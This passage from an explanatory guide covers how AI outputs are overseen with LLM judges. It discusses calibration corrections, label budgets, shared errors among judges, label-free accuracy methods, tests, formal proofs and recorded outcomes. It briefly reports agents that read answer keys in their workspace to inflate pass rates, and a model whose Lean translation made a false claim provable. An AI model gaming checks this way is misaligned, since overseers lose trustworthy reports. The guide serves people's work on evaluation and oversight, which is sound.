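| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's calibration set for both | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
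| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration sets | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to +0.346) |
| PPI++, separate sets, same total labels as the shared set | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | +0.137 (+0.042 to +0.224) |
| PPI++, separate sets, twice the labels | +0.142 (+0.090 to +0.195) | +0.133 (+0.082 to +0.185) |

An overseer using the shared calibration set would have reported that the better system was 22 or 33 points worse, with a confidence interval that seemed to leave no doubt.

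The raw pass rates already gave the gap the wrong sign. Both judges passed about 75% of Gemma's correct answers but more than 97% of Qwen's. Sharing the calibration set then widened the estimated gap to about 2.6 times its raw size with Mistral Large as judge and 1.9 times with Gemma 4 31B. When the correction uses the same error rates for both systems, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, so a shared correction cannot correct the sign as long as J is positive. For Mistral Large, J on Qwen's answers was 0.382, so the raw gap of −0.127 became −0.33.

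Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may have been reasonable. Fiedler's prompt asked whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the answer key records only the final letter. If Gemma often reached the right letter through insufficient reasoning, a judge that failed those answers was following the prompt correctly, even though the answers matched the key.

PPI++ got the direction right but made the gap about three times too large. Fiedler attributes this to poor judge quality. The random split seems to have contributed too, because Gemma happened to do better on the labelled questions than on the rest. Mistral Large was so bad at grading Gemma that PPI++ gave its verdicts almost no weight, so the estimate of about 81% for Gemma is practically its score on the labelled questions.

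Fiedler proposes two diagnostics. One is J, calculated for each system separately. The other is ΔJ, the difference between the two values.

| Biology | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | ΔJ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |

A low J means that any correction will be unreliable, and an interval for ΔJ that excludes zero is a reason not to share a calibration set between systems. Both warning signs would have appeared here. However, calculating them requires labels for both systems, which removes much of the saving in labelling.

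A ΔJ near zero does not make sharing safe, as Fiedler acknowledges. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one system, and the reverse on another. J is 0.6 both times. If both systems are 70% accurate, their pass rates are 72% and 52%, and the shared correction turns a true gap of zero into 33 points. Something similar happened on Fiedler's engineering questions with Mistral Large as judge. The interval for ΔJ included zero, but specificity differed by 16 points between the systems. The true gap was +0.012 and the shared estimate was +0.208, with an interval of +0.122 to +0.319. It would be safer to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, since the error in the system without its own labels is

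(θ × difference in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × difference in specificity) / J

where θ is that system's accuracy and J comes from the borrowed calibration set.

The problem was milder on the mathematics questions, where the systems were practically level (a gap of +0.003) and ΔJ again looked harmless. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero, while the PPI++ estimates were within about a point of the truth. Fiedler's study covers two small systems, four subjects and yes-or-no verdicts, so it can't establish how often shared calibration produces errors this large, but it does show that a published comparison should state which system's answers the calibration labels came from. Fiedler also asks evaluators to report the judge's error rates for each system, and to weaken their claims when the diagnostics look bad instead of picking the method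 with the most favourable result.

### How many trusted labels to collect

If each new system needs its own labels, the overseer has to budget for them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) treats this as a **two-stage design** in which the judge grades all N items and people then grade a random n of them. An estimator similar to PPI combines the two sets of grades.

The calculation starts with n*, the number of human labels the project would need if it had no judge. It also needs R², the share of the variation in human labels that the judge's verdicts can predict. Kim's formula rearranges to

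n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N)

Suppose a project would need 200 human labels without a judge. With an R² of 0.70 and 2,000 judged items, it needs 0.30 / (0.005 − 0.00035), or 65 human labels. Judging more items lowers this only slightly, because n cannot fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

An R² of 0.70 is hard to reach with pass-or-fail verdicts. If half the answers are correct, the judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 92% each. The judge in the running example has an R² of about 0.38, which would reduce the number of labels needed from 200 to about 127. R² also has to be estimated from a pilot study, which may overestimate it. If a project plans for 0.70 and collects 65 labels, but the true value is 0.50, it gets the precision of about 126 labels instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a cautiously low value.

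Human labels are most useful where the judge is weak. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, in which R² is 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. To match 200 human labels, the design that needs the fewest labels takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. The saving is modest here, and sampling at different rates is worth the trouble mainly when the judge is very good on most of the items and very bad on the rest.

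### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

A developer testing its strongest model often has no better model to use as the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, however many items the judge grades.

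The theorem assumes that labels and verdicts are both binary and that the labelled items are a random sample. The method must be unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated samples, and may use only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the items. The judge's verdicts must match the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right.

Dorner and colleagues first prove that no unbiased method of this kind has a lower variance than PPI with the best weight. With unlimited verdicts, that method removes a share of the variance equal to R². To see why R² can't exceed one half, let b be the system's accuracy.

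1. Imagine guessing whether each answer is correct from the judge's verdict alone. Always guessing "correct" is wrong on 1 − b of the items. Following the judge is no better, because the judge is wrong at least that often. Reversing the judge or always guessing "incorrect" is no better either.
2. Among items with the same verdict, let r be the share that are correct. The best guess is wrong on a share equal to the smaller of r and 1 − r. The variance is r(1 − r), which is at least half of that share, because the larger of the two numbers is at least one half.
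3. Averaged over both verdicts, the variance that remains once the verdict is known is therefore at least (1 − b)/2.
4. Without the judge, the variance is b(1 − b). The share that remains is at least (1 − b)/2 divided by b(1 − b), which is 1/(2b). Since b can't exceed 1, at least half the variance remains.

So each trusted label is worth at most 2b labels, which is always less than two. Many judges provide much less than that. For example, a judge might agree with the truth on 90% of 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. If it passes 850 of the correct answers and rejects 50 of the incorrect ones, R² is about 0.20, and 200 trusted labels give as precise an estimate as 249 would without the judge. If it passes 800 of the correct answers and rejects all 100 incorrect ones, agreement is still 90%, but R² is 0.44 and the 200 labels are equivalent to 360. An overseer therefore can't tell from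 overall agreement how many labels a judge will save.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the most that a judge could reduce the number of labels needed on real benchmarks, using models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, this reduction was less than half in every case except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was less than half even in several cases where the judge was somewhat better than the system, although the theorem allows a larger reduction there. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little, but the reduction was still less than half when the system was stronger than the judge.

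The limit rises as the judge becomes more accurate than the system. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, labels can be worth up to four times as much, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to twenty times. A judge therefore helps most on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, perhaps because the judge has a reference answer. It can also help with weak systems that a company uses to save money, since stronger models can judge them.

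### The corrected figure is only as good as its labels

Every method here treats the trusted labels as the truth, so it estimates how often the labellers would mark an answer correct. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and the labellers recognise every correct answer but also accept a fifth of the wrong ones. With enough labels from a random sample, their average will approach 76%, as will the Rogan–Gladen and PPI estimates. Collecting more labels of the same kind will only narrow the interval around 76%. A judge that rejects the wrong answers the labellers accepted will also appear to have a lower sensitivity, and the correction will count those correct rejections as errors.

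## Errors that judges share

When one judge is unreliable and trusted labels are expensive, taking the majority verdict of several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely, the majority is right 90% of the time. If all nine are wrong on the same items, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

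### The effective number of votes

To measure the overlap, score each judge 1 on the items it gets wrong and 0 on the rest, and let ρ (rho) be the average correlation between two judges' scores. A panel of k judges then has this many effective votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling. Averaging k independent scores divides their variance by k, but if the scores have correlation ρ, their average has (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times the variance of a single score. The effective number is how many independent judges would give an average with the same variance. It is k when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1, and for any positive ρ it never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the panel.

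Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli took their majority label as the truth. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel had

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes

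All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, or 5.1%. Independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one pair. The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A simulation of independent judges reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it appeared, since 9% of unanimous labels were wrong.

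Some of these errors may be defensible judgments, because Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those on which people disagreed most. But that can't explain all of them, since the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a benchmark with fixed right answers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456.

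### A panel that beat its best member

A panel with few effective votes can still be more accurate than its best judge. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each, to check whether the text of a product listing supported a stated attribute, such as a silver finish. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. The majority was right on about 95% of 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%.

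The comparison is biased towards the panel, however. The program that generated the listings also labelled them, and the researchers accepted its label without review whenever the panel's majority agreed. The panel therefore could not be marked wrong on those products, which made up 88.9% of the total. An expert's audit of 400 of them implies that about 2% of all products have a wrong label that the panel got credit for matching. The best judge would need to be right on about half or more of these mislabelled products to erase the panel's lead, so the lead is probably real but may be less than three points.

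The effective number of votes can't predict whether a panel will beat its best member, because it depends only on pairs of judges. Consider two panels of three judges, each grading four items:

| Item | Wrong in panel A | Wrong in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | All three |
| 2 | Judges 1 and 2 | Judge 1 |
| 3 | Judges 1 and 3 | Judge 2 |
| 4 | Judges 2 and 3 | Judge 3 |

In both panels, every judge is wrong on two items and every pair of judges is wrong together on one, so ρ is 0 and there are three effective votes. But the majority is right on one item in panel A and on three in panel B. All three judges are wrong on the remaining item in panel B, so no vote could get it right.

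Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models all get the same question wrong. They all failed 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The estimate is rough because it rests on 17 problems, and some of those may have a faulty answer key, which would make every model look wrong. If the key is right, no method of choosing among the models' answers could score above 94.8%.

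### Judges that mark their own mistakes as correct

Shared errors also distort a single judge's scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options.

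The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. In an invented example of how this happens, a judge answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and grades two other models by whether they agree with it. When the judge and a model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

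| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Questions both it and the judge get right | 560 | 780 |
| Questions both get wrong | 160 | 80 |
| Same wrong answer, marked correct | 96 | 48 |
| Score from the judge | 65.6% | 82.8% |

The judge shrinks a 30-point gap to about 17 points. If the weaker model's errors had been independent of the judge's, the judge would have underestimated that model, scoring it at about 51%. Because they share errors, the judge overestimates it instead. A judge that reads the reasoning instead of comparing final answers might catch some of these mistakes, but the experiment did not test that.

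### Whether errors grow more alike as models improve

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure called **CAPA**, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

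This has the same form as kappa, but the chance term depends on how accurate the models are. To find the observed agreement on a question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add the products, then average over all questions. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has m options, chance agreement is

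a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

In the example above, the judge and the weaker model agree on 65.6% of questions. With four options and every answer treated as certain, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4/3 = 0.507, so CAPA is 0.149/0.493, or about 0.30.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. Average CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. They also had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models, and every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

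Part of the trend could come from mistakes in the answer key. If 3% of the key is wrong, two models that answer every question correctly will give the same answers to that 3%, be marked wrong on all of them, and have a CAPA of 1. This matters more as models approach perfect accuracy. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main cause, but this finding doesn't rule out a faulty key.

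Both studies used models from early 2025 or before. Work from 2026 shows that errors still overlap heavily in newer models, but it doesn't settle whether the overlap keeps growing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied decision models, which are judges that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. It compared 84 of the most confident errors made by one of these, Jev, with verdicts from three inexpensive language models made by OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The language models repeated Jev's error in 96% of their verdicts, against about 50% expected if the errors were independent. With each company's higher-priced model, the figure was 95%. Two of the higher-priced models were older than the ones they replaced, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test the effect of capability. Human raters had also disagreed on most of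 the items with several ratings, so some of Jev's errors may be debatable.

The overlap seems to vary a lot between tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models count as about 1.2 independent votes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, but its 62 questions are too few to rule out a value near 0.35.

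Choosing judges from different developers may help less than an overseer would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two judges both accept a false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering ρ to 0.26 would reduce that share to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 but using judges that each accept only 15% of false claims would reduce it to 6.8%. In tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share accepted by both fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The verdicts in those tests came from simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity,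 and with a second type of classifier the share did not fall at all.

### Estimating accuracy with no answer key

All these studies needed a reference to identify the errors. Two older methods estimate how accurate raters are from their verdicts alone. The first, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, relies on the fact that a rater who often disagrees with everyone else is probably unreliable. It works like this:

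1. Guess the right answer for each item by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate each rater's sensitivity and specificity and the share of items that are correct.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is correct, so that accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

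Suppose judges A, B and C grade 1,000 answers, half of which are correct. For simplicity, each judge accepts wrong answers as often as it rejects correct ones, so one accuracy figure describes its performance.

| Who disagrees with the other two | Answers | Final probability that the dissenter is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 510 | – |
| C | 230 | 6% |
| B | 150 | 16% |
| A | 110 | 49% |

Taking the majority as true makes A 89% accurate, B 85% and C 77%. The chance that A is right and both others are wrong is then 0.89 × 0.15 × 0.23 = 0.031, and the chance of the reverse is 0.11 × 0.85 × 0.77 = 0.072. So when A disagrees with both others, it is right with probability 0.031/0.103, or 30%, rather than the 0% implied by majority voting. Recalculating the accuracies with such probabilities gives 88%, 82% and 72%. After more rounds they settle at 90%, 80% and 70%, the figures used to construct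 the example. At those accuracies, A's vote counts for almost as much as the other two combined.

Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit the same data equally well if every right answer were reversed, so the user has to assume that the judges are mostly better than guessing.

Two judges and one set of items provide too little information to estimate the judges' accuracy. The overseer observes three independent quantities: how often both judges pass an answer, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does. The five unknowns are each judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of correct answers. In 1980 Hui and Walter solved this problem for medical tests by using two populations with different rates of disease. For model judges, the populations could be answers from a strong chatbot and a weak one. The second population adds three observed quantities but only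 one unknown, its own share of correct answers, so there are six of each.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the judges' sensitivities, c₁ and c₂ their specificities, and θ the share of correct answers in one population. Then

both pass = θs₁s₂ + (1 − θ)(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

only the first passes = θs₁(1 − s₂) + (1 − θ)(1 − c₁)c₂

only the second passes = θ(1 − s₁)s₂ + (1 − θ)c₁(1 − c₂)

A computer finds the values that satisfy these equations for both populations. The two values of θ must differ, and each judge must have the same error rates in both populations. The second condition can fail for model judges, as it did in Fiedler's study.

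### How two bad judges can look excellent

Both methods multiply the judges' probabilities, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the truth. Among the incorrect answers, the probability that one judge is fooled must be the same whether or not the other is.

Suppose two judges grade answers only by tone, passing confident ones and rejecting hesitant ones, and each independently misreads the tone 2% of the time. Suppose also that 90% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect answers sound confident. The judges grade 10,000 answers from a strong chatbot that is right 80% of the time and 10,000 from a weak one that is right 30% of the time.

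| | Both pass | Only the first passes | Only the second passes | Neither passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong chatbot | 8,068 | 196 | 196 | 1,540 |
| Weak chatbot | 6,628 | 196 | 196 | 2,980 |

Two excellent judges with independent errors could produce exactly the same counts, and that is the explanation the Hui–Walter method will give:

| | Hui–Walter estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge's sensitivity | 98% | 88% |
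| Each judge's specificity | 98% | 40% |
| Strong chatbot's accuracy | 84% | 80% |
| Weak chatbot's accuracy | 69% | 30% |

The method has measured tone instead of correctness. The equations fit the counts perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem. Adding a third judge that also relies on tone and running Dawid–Skene would give the same false reassurance. A few trusted labels would expose the problem quickly. About 61% of the weak chatbot's answers that both judges pass are wrong, so a person checking 20 of them would find about 12 errors on average.

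Dawid–Skene has had mixed results on real panels. On Kohli's main dataset it scored 70.7%, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority, though on another it gained 0.8 points. Statisticians have extended both methods to allow for correlated errors, but each correlation is another unknown, and estimating it requires more judges, more populations or outside information.

### Checks that do not assume independence

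Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that finds some shared errors without labels. The overseer shows each judge two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both judges accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. If this happens on 6 of 100 pairs, the judges share an error on at least 6% of the false claims.

This would catch the judges that rely on tone, because both claims sound equally confident, but it would miss two judges that both believe 61 is larger than 72. They would accept the false claim and reject the true one without contradicting themselves. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that pairs of models jointly accepted were false, and the check could prove only 2% to 11%. Gorbett and colleagues also prove that verdicts alone can't rule out more shared mistakes, because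 swapping which claim in a pair is true turns a shared right answer into a shared mistake without changing the verdicts.

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff working paper, tests a label by checking whether a model can use it to write something like the original text. Suppose a model labels a passage from a bank's annual report "negative". The model then writes many new negative passages on the same subject, and a program measures how similar they are in meaning to the original and to one another. The test rejects the label if the new passages resemble the original much less than they resemble one another.

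Two other conditions must hold first. The model should recover the intended label when it labels its own new passages (at least 90% of the time in Hansen's experiments). Passages written for different labels must differ enough in meaning. These conditions rule out a model that writes nearly the same passage for every label.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrongly said that the bank's passage discussed investments, and the test rejected that label. But the test also rejected a correct label on another passage. In a larger trial on sentences from financial news, it validated 82% of the model's labels where the human raters had all agreed and 68% where they had often disagreed. The model's labels matched the human labels on 92% of the first group and 65% of the second.

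Whenever the model and the raters differed, the raters had chosen "neutral", and the test result often matched the model's label. Hansen suggests that the model detected effects on share prices that people missed. The examples make this plausible, but a model that reads too much into neutral news could produce the same result, because the "positive" passages it writes would reflect the same tendency.

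Hansen acknowledges that the test can't detect a model whose labelling and writing errors cancel out, such as one that swaps "positive" and "negative" in both tasks, but considers this very unlikely. That is probably right for sentiment, but the risk seems greater if an overseer uses the test for correctness. A model that mistakes confidence for correctness would label a confident wrong answer "correct". It would also write confident answers when asked for correct ones and hesitant answers when asked for incorrect ones, so it could pass all three tests.

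## Building standards that do not rest on opinion

If every judge on a panel makes the same mistake, adding another judge of the same kind won't reveal it. The overseer needs evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the output, such as tests, proofs, recorded outcomes or planted errors. People still choose what to test, what to prove, which outcomes to count and which errors to plant, so these standards need checking too.

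### Executable tests

An **executable test** runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expects. It takes little effort to repeat and usually gives the same outcome whoever runs it. But a pass shows only that the program gave the expected result on that input, and the expectation may be wrong or too narrow.

Suppose the task is to return the marks of the two best students in a class, and the project has a single test:

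```python
def solution_a(marks):                 # correct
    return sorted(marks)[-2:]

def solution_b(marks):                 # wrong: set() drops repeated marks
    return sorted(set(marks), reverse=True)[:2]

def test(solution):
    assert solution([62, 91, 75]) == [91, 75]
```

Solution A returns 75 and 91, which are the right marks. The test rejects this correct program because it requires the higher mark first, although the task did not specify an order. Solution B returns 91 and 75 and passes, but in a class with marks of 91, 91 and 62 it would return 91 and 62 instead of 91 and 91, the marks of the two best students. Audits of the programming benchmark SWE-bench have found both kinds of mistake, with tests rejecting correct programs and accepting incorrect ones.

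A better test ignores the order and adds a second case:

```python
def better_test(solution):
    assert sorted(solution([62, 91, 75])) == [75, 91]
    assert sorted(solution([91, 91, 62])) == [91, 91]
```

Engineers look for remaining gaps with **mutation testing**. They take a correct solution, make many copies with one small fault in each, and run the tests on every copy. If a faulty copy passes, the tests are missing something. Here are five faults inserted into solution A:

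| Inserted fault | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Returns only the highest mark | Caught | Caught |
| Returns the two lowest marks | Caught | Caught |
| Returns the last two marks in the list without sorting | Missed | Caught |
| Drops repeated marks | Missed | Caught |
| Returns the highest mark twice | Caught | Missed |

The first case alone catches three of the five faults, and the two cases together catch all of them. Someone still has to judge whether each change that survives the tests is harmless or reveals a gap in them. For example, if an engineer alters solution A to sort from highest to lowest and take the first two marks, the program still returns the right marks and ought to pass.

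Mutation testing estimates a test suite's specificity, the share of incorrect programs that it rejects. To estimate its sensitivity, the share of correct programs that it accepts, an overseer can run the suite on several correct solutions by programmers who haven't seen the tests. Neither check helps much if everyone involved has misread the task in the same way.

Tests of text need a rule for what counts as a match, and that rule can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that finds risky passages in contracts. The test counted the distinct words in the system's quotation and the human reviewer's quotation combined, and the system passed if at least half of those words appeared in both. Correct quotations failed because they left out boilerplate. If the reviewer marked a clause of 40 distinct words and the system quoted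 only the 18 that matter, the overlap would be 18/40, or 0.45, and the quotation would fail. A quotation that left out only the word "not" would score 39/40 and pass.

A system may also score high because it found the answers. Some of Wahi's agents read answer keys stored in their workspace, and their pass rate was 100% when the true rate was 68%. The obvious fix is to isolate the agents from the answers. Wahi also plants "canary" cases that no agent can pass without cheating. One way to make such a case would be to store a deliberately wrong answer, since a system that gives that answer has probably read the key.

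### Formal proofs

Tests always leave some inputs untried, and an attacker who searches for a fault needs to find only one input that triggers it. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, then 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing it (0.999 to the power of 1,000).

A **formal proof** can cover every input. Someone describes the program and the property it should have in a language precise enough for a computer, such as Lean or Rocq. A person or a model then writes the proof, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the definitions and from the axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs a good job for language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense and the model can try again. The overseer has to trust the checker, which is small, but not the author of the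 proof.

Until recently, proving software correct took too much work for most projects. Proving that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, does what its specification requires took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from the libraries' existing **fuzz tests**, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude proved that the crashes could not happen, in some cases after patching bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

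EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library. The proofs show that for inputs under 64 MB, the compiled test program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. They assume a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, and the test programs run a single thread. The proofs therefore don't cover other kinds of processor, larger inputs, or functions that none of the test programs calls.

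They also don't establish that a library gives the right answer. A program can add up an invoice incorrectly without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs, which break the implicit rules for how software should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To prove that an answer is right, someone has to write down what counts as right.

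It is hard to state a requirement completely. For the exam marks, an engineer might require that no student left out has a higher mark than a student included. A program that returns an empty list satisfies that requirement, and so does one that returns the whole class. The engineer also has to specify that the list contains exactly two marks, that both come from the class, and what should happen if the class has only one student. If the engineer omits these conditions, the checker will still accept a correct proof of the weaker requirement.

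*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a model made a false claim provable. The claim was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. When the model translated the claim into Lean, it declared x to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number x satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption can never be true, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption. The theorem was therefore meaningless, even though the checker worked correctly.

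Mistakes of this kind seem common when models write the statements. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's graduate-level statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Specifications written by people aren't reliably better. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified programs, and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries.

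An overseer can test a formal statement much as they would test a test suite. A good specification should accept outputs known to be right and reject outputs known to be wrong, so trying the empty list would have exposed the weak requirement above. The overseer can also look for at least one example that satisfies all the assumptions, which is impossible for 3^x = 5. If a trusted version of the statement exists, a program can compare the two, though most software has no such version. Anthropic made this comparison when Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

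The description of the program needs a separate check, because a proof about an inaccurate copy may not apply to the original. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had a model copy functions from Python's main implementation into Lean. Before trying to prove anything, they compared the outputs of each copy and the real function on tens of thousands of inputs. A second agent that hadn't written the copy also reviewed the work. By November, 4,071 functions had passed. Part of the argument again depends on testing, which can miss rare differences between the copy and the original.

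Finally, someone should list what the proof assumes. The Ethereum Foundation did so for a published verification of SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. Some assumptions were standard, such as the correctness of Lean's core. Others were not, including the correctness of certain lookup tables and the consistency of the memory, and a reader who saw only the words "formally verified" would not have known about them.

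### Recorded outcomes

Many targets cannot be checked by running or proving anything, but can be checked against later events, such as whether a forecast comes true, whether a patient develops a disease, or whether another laboratory gets the same result when it repeats an experiment. To use such an outcome as a standard, an overseer has to record beforehand both the prediction and the rule for deciding what happened.

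The **Brier score**, a common way to score a forecast, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A single outcome is weak evidence about the forecaster, since unlikely events sometimes happen. The average over a few hundred forecasts is much more informative.

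People still have to decide what counts. If the question is "Will there be a major cyberattack this year?", they may disagree about what "major" means. A question that specifies a threshold and a source, such as a loss of over $100 million in a particular insurer's annual report, leaves less room for disagreement, but it may not be quite what the overseer wanted to know. To find out how much judgement remains, two people can resolve the same questions separately and compare their answers. They can also check a sample against the original records for clerical errors.

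Delay in resolving questions can bias a forecaster's score. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2030, and this is exactly right. By the end of 2027, perhaps 12 have happened, but hardly any can have resolved as "no" because there are still three years to go. An overseer who scores only the resolved questions will find that 12 out of 12 happened and conclude that 30% was far too low. It is safer to group questions by deadline and score each group only after its deadline has passed.

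Developers can test a language model's forecasts without waiting for outcomes by using events that happened after its training data ends. This works if the model has no access to later information. A search tool can easily return an article written after the event, and a model that reads it is no longer forecasting.

Outcomes can also be missing, as with the untreated mammograms and the refused loans described earlier. When nobody knows why they are missing, the overseer can still work out the range of possible results. If a system made 200 predictions and 120 of the 150 with known outcomes were right, its accuracy on those 150 is 80%. Its accuracy on all 200 is between 60%, if the other 50 were all wrong, and 85%, if they were all right. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the missing cases.

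Repeated experiments are a stronger standard than expert opinion for whether a scientific finding is true, but their results can also be wrong. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported repeating 100 published studies. Of the originals, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, compared with 36% of the repeats. A repeat can fail even when the original finding was true. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five, so a system that correctly identified every true finding would still be marked wrong on about a fifth of them.

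A standard is hardest to build when acting on the prediction changes the outcome. Suppose a hospital tool correctly identifies 100 patients who each have a 40% risk of a dangerous infection. Doctors treat them all, the treatment halves the risk, and about 20 fall ill instead of 40. Judged by the recorded outcomes, the tool appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If developers retrain it on those records, it may learn that such patients are fairly safe and stop flagging them.

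Conversely, a worthless tool can look accurate. If a tool picks patients at random and labels them unlikely to survive, doctors might give those patients less intensive care. If their death rate then rises from 10% to 20%, the tool will appear in the records to have identified the sickest patients.

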